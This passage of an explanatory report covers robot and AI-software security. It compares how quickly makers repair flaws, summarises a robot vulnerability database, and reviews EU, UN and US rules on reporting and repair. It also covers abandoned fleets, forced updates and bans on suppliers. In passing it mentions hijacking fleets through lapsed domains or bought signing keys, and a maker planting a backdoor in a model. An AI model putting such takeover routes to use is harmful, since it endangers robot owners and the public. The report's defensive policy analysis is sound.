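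Some makers used to leave repairs entirely to their customers. *Robot vulnerabilities, contributing publicly, getting acknowledged and raising the awareness* quotes an unnamed manufacturer at a 2018 robotics conference as saying of its robots' known flaws, "we leave solving those up to the end user". A customer without the source code or the signing key usually can't fix these flaws.

### From report to repair

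The clocks in this table start at different points, so the comparison is rough.

| Case | Time to repair |
|---|---|
| Subaru's staff website | About 16 hours after the report |
| DJI's vacuums | About two weeks after DJI's own review found the flaw |
| UniBLEed (Unitree G1) | About two months from the report to the cloud repair |
| Shark's vacuums | 141 days, from 1 March to 20 July 2026 |
| UniPwn (several Unitree robots) | Still open more than four months after the researchers first contacted Unitree |
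| Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 | No fix listed more than four months after publication |

The start date for the last row comes from INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12991* (2026), published on 27 July.

Technical difficulty doesn't explain Shark's 141 days, since the repair needed no new firmware. SharkNinja acknowledged the report in March, according to CyberInsider. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) points out that the company's policy is to send regular updates about reported flaws until it resolves them. The repair came only a week after tokay0 published, so publication probably sped it up.

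Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish it. In *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, the security firm Alias Robotics commits to that limit, or to publishing earlier if the maker releases a fix. The deadline pressures slow companies, but if it passes without a fix, attackers learn about the flaw while the machines are still vulnerable. When a flaw affects a whole fleet, a researcher can reduce that danger by first announcing that the flaw exists and later publishing how to exploit it.

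Slow repair is an old problem in robotics. In 2017 two researchers from the security firm IOActive warned half a dozen robot makers about nearly 50 flaws. Firstpost reported that, months later, the makers had addressed only a few.

### A database of robot flaws

Six cases can't show what is typical, but an open database of flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them gives a broader picture. The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hackers' conference, launched it on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports its first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November.

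| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can reach the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| Robot-specific, and open to attack over a network with no login or user action | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot-specific, with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot-specific, with possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

For AI software, 90% of the records had confirmed evidence of a fix. The safety figure is the group's own judgement of what could happen, not a count of attacks.

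The database includes only flaws that somebody has found and made public, so it contains more about robots that researchers can afford to buy and take apart. The first row covers only the flaws that the group has assessed. The 65.5% is a share of known flaws, so it doesn't mean that strangers can hijack two-thirds of robots.

According to CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity*, the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 organise the group's hacking events, and VicOne helped build the database. VicOne (2026) describes itself as a seller of cybersecurity software and a subsidiary of the security company Trend Micro, so it benefits if customers think robots are insecure. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the group vendor-neutral. Because the database is open, outsiders can at least check the records behind the percentages.

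A fix may exist even when a database doesn't list one. Many databases build on CVE entries, the numbered public records of individual flaws. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database*, a forum post about an earlier database, quotes the CVE programme's explanation that its entries don't contain fix information. Database staff have to look for it elsewhere, and the maker may not have published any. In NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, the entry for the Go2 messaging flaw links to the researcher's article, the robot's shop page and a security firm's advisory, but not to any patch or notice from Unitree.

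Repairs on a server are especially easy to miss because they don't produce a new firmware version. Even firmware fixes can be hard to confirm. In August The Hacker News could not verify that any firmware version fixed UniBLEed. Modern Robotics & A.I. has since reported that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked it.

Poor records probably don't explain the whole gap between robots and AI software. Robots would reach 90% only if the group had missed existing fixes for about 103 (80%) of the 128 flaws without confirmed evidence. The group may have missed some AI software fixes too, in which case robots would need even more missed fixes to close the gap. A more likely reason is that AI software often has public code and change lists, while a robot fix has to work on particular hardware and may never be made public.

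Many owners may not have installed a fix even after it is confirmed. According to the Hellohas entry, the maker told JVN that it had notified all users and updated every affected product, which is more than most operators can hope for.

### What the law requires

None of the main rules for vehicles and robots gives a number of days within which a maker must have a security repair ready.

| Rule | Who is bound, and from when | What they must report | What they must repair |
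|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 (vehicle cybersecurity) | Makers of cars, vans, lorries and buses. In the EU, new types since July 2022 and all new vehicles since July 2024 | Results of their monitoring, including new attacks, at least once a year | Flaws that need a response, within a "reasonable timeframe" |
| UN Regulation 156 (vehicle software updates) | Makers of vehicles that can receive updates, with the same EU dates | Updates that affect a vehicle's approved features | Nothing directly, but a vehicle must stay safe if an update fails |
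| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of connected products, with lighter duties for importers and sellers. Reporting since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | Flaws under active attack and severe incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours | Flaws, without delay, during a support period that is normally at least five years |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Makers of machinery, including delivery and factory robots, from 20 January 2027 | Machines that present a safety risk, immediately | Machines that break the rules, by correction, withdrawal or recall |
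| US Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles | Importers and makers of passenger vehicles. Software from model year 2027, hardware from model year 2030 | A declaration that they comply | Nothing |

In the United States, the duty to repair vehicles comes from the older law on safety recalls. A carmaker that finds a safety defect has five working days to report it to the road-safety regulator, and generally has to fix it free of charge. Fiat Chrysler issued its recall under this law after the Jeep hack.

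The Cyber Resilience Act matters most for the robots in this report because it covers household and delivery robots, as well as the maker's own cloud functions if the product needs them. After the 24-hour warning, the maker must send a fuller notice within 72 hours of learning of the problem and, for an exploited flaw, a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround.

Even so, the Act would have done little for owners in a case like Shark's. The reporting duty applies only when there are active attacks or a severe incident, and there is no public evidence of either. The repair duty starts in December 2027 and doesn't cover a vacuum sold before then unless someone substantially modifies it. The Act also doesn't require businesses that use robots to install the updates they receive. It excludes cars because they have their own rules. The Machinery Regulation excludes household vacuums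 with Wi-Fi.

None of these texts names model weights or system prompts, so the definitions decide whether a change to them counts.

Regulation 156 is the clearest rule. It defines software as digital data and instructions, and treats a change of settings as part of an update. Weights stored in a car fit that definition, and a prompt stored there probably does too. It is less clear whether the definition covers a prompt that the maker edits on a server.

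The Cyber Resilience Act defines software as computer code, which arguably excludes a model's weights. But the Act applies to the whole product, so it still covers changes to weights or prompts that weaken the product's security or change its intended purpose. A company that makes such a change and then sells the robots takes on the maker's duties. The Act probably doesn't cover a language model that a robot reaches through another company's cloud, unless that company developed the model under the robot maker's responsibility.

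Responsibility under the Machinery Regulation depends on physical safety. The delivery company could become legally responsible as the manufacturer if it installed weights itself, in a way the maker had not planned for, and they created a new danger that required new protective measures. A prompt that changes how a robot greets people would not make the company the manufacturer. The regulation also requires machines to keep evidence of changes to safety-relevant software and its configuration, which would help investigators after a hijack.

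The US rule covers software that directly enables a vehicle's outside connections or automated driving. Model weights that steer a car probably qualify, but the rule excludes firmware and most open-source software, so a maker could argue that particular components are exempt.

### When the maker has gone

A legal duty to repair gives users little protection if the company that owes it no longer exists. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a maker that is closing down to warn the authorities and, as far as it can, its users, but it doesn't require anyone else to take over the repairs.

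Vorwerk closed its robot-vacuum subsidiary Neato in 2023 and promised to keep the cloud service running for at least five years, but in 2025 it announced an early shutdown, partly because of newer security requirements. Owners could still start a vacuum with its button. Owners of Moxie, a children's robot that relied on a language model in the cloud, fared better. When its maker, Embodied, ran out of money in late 2024, the company released software that let them run a replacement server themselves.

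A hijacker can also take over an abandoned fleet. If the maker lets its domain name lapse while robots still look it up, a stranger can buy the name, much as Sekoia's researchers did with PlugX's old server address. The stranger could then send live commands to robots that accept whatever server answers at the old address, but robots that check both the server's certificate and every update's signature would refuse them. Whoever buys a bankrupt maker's signing keys can update every robot that still accepts those keys.

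An operator has to protect itself while the maker is still financially sound. The delivery company could require the maker to give an independent custodian the source code, the build tools and a way to transfer signing authority. The custodian would release them if the maker closed or stopped support. Once a year, an engineer should build the firmware from the deposited files and install it on one robot, because a missing file could prevent the build. The maker's last update should replace the maker's keys with the operator's and remove the maker's remote access.

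The deposit costs money and creates another place to steal from. If the operator can't get one, it should plan to replace the robots when support ends. A company that expects to run robots for ten years but buys only five years of support leaves them unprotected for the last five.

### Should owners have to accept updates?

The best argument for forced updates is that an unrepaired robot endangers people other than its owner. Voluntary repair can be slow, as it was with the Conficker worm.

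Updating most robots also slows a worm that spreads between them. In the warehouse model, each compromised robot at first takes over 0.5 others an hour, so the number of infected robots doubles every 1.4 hours. If 95% of the robots have the repair, only one attempt in 20 reaches a vulnerable robot, and the doubling time rises to about 28 hours. So a system that updates robots by default and lets a few owners refuse may get most of the benefit of compulsory updates.

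Owners have good reasons to want to decline or delay updates. A captured update channel is more dangerous if nobody can decline what it sends, and CrowdStrike's faulty file spread so far partly because customers couldn't delay it. Updates can also undo an owner's precautions, as Yarbo's did when they restored the shared root password. After an update, a factory may need to repeat its safety tests before a robot arm works near people again.

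The Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to switch on automatic security updates by default where they suit the product, but lets users postpone them or opt out. That seems right for a robot vacuum, but for heavy robots in public places, a deadline would be better. A robot that still lacks an urgent repair after seven days could finish its delivery, return to the depot and stay there until someone installs the repair. Several people acting together should be able to extend the deadline, in case the repair turns out to be faulty.

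### Bans on suppliers from particular countries

The US connected-vehicle rule bars certain software and hardware from companies with specified links to China or Russia. The argument for such a ban is that a valid signature gives no protection if a government orders the maker to sign a malicious update, and tests may miss a backdoor that the maker planted in a model. Ruter had a similar worry about its Chinese buses, although it found no misuse.

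The public record gives less support for using bans to fix ordinary bad security. SharkNinja, whose flaw exposed one of the largest fleets, is a Massachusetts firm, as Rogerson notes, and Ghost Robotics is also American. After finding repeated flaws in Unitree's robots, Makris asked in IEEE Spectrum whether the company was adding them on purpose or developing its products sloppily, and called both answers equally bad. They are equally bad for someone whose robot has been hijacked, but they need different remedies. Inspections and repair deadlines can improve a careless maker but can't do much about one acting on a state's orders.

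Bans can also hinder repairs. The US rule exempts software from before 17 March 2026, but only if no company with the barred links maintains or alters it afterwards. This condition stops such a supplier from adding malicious code, but also from fixing flaws, so the carmaker has to maintain code it didn't write.

A ban may serve industrial policy as well as security. The US communications regulator keeps a Covered List of equipment it considers a security risk, and new models on the list can't get approval for sale. Vacuum Wars reports that Matic's robot floor cleaner received a conditional exemption that depends partly on a plan to move production to the United States, but moving production doesn't correct a faulty permission policy in the cloud.

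For fleets that could cause mass harm, such as driverless cars, barring suppliers that a hostile state can compel seems defensible, provided someone else has the code and keys to repair the vehicles already on the road. For vacuums and small delivery robots, it would make more sense to set the same conditions for every supplier. The owner must be able to cut off remote access, the robot must be able to work without the maker's server where the job allows, and outside assessors must be able to inspect the update system.
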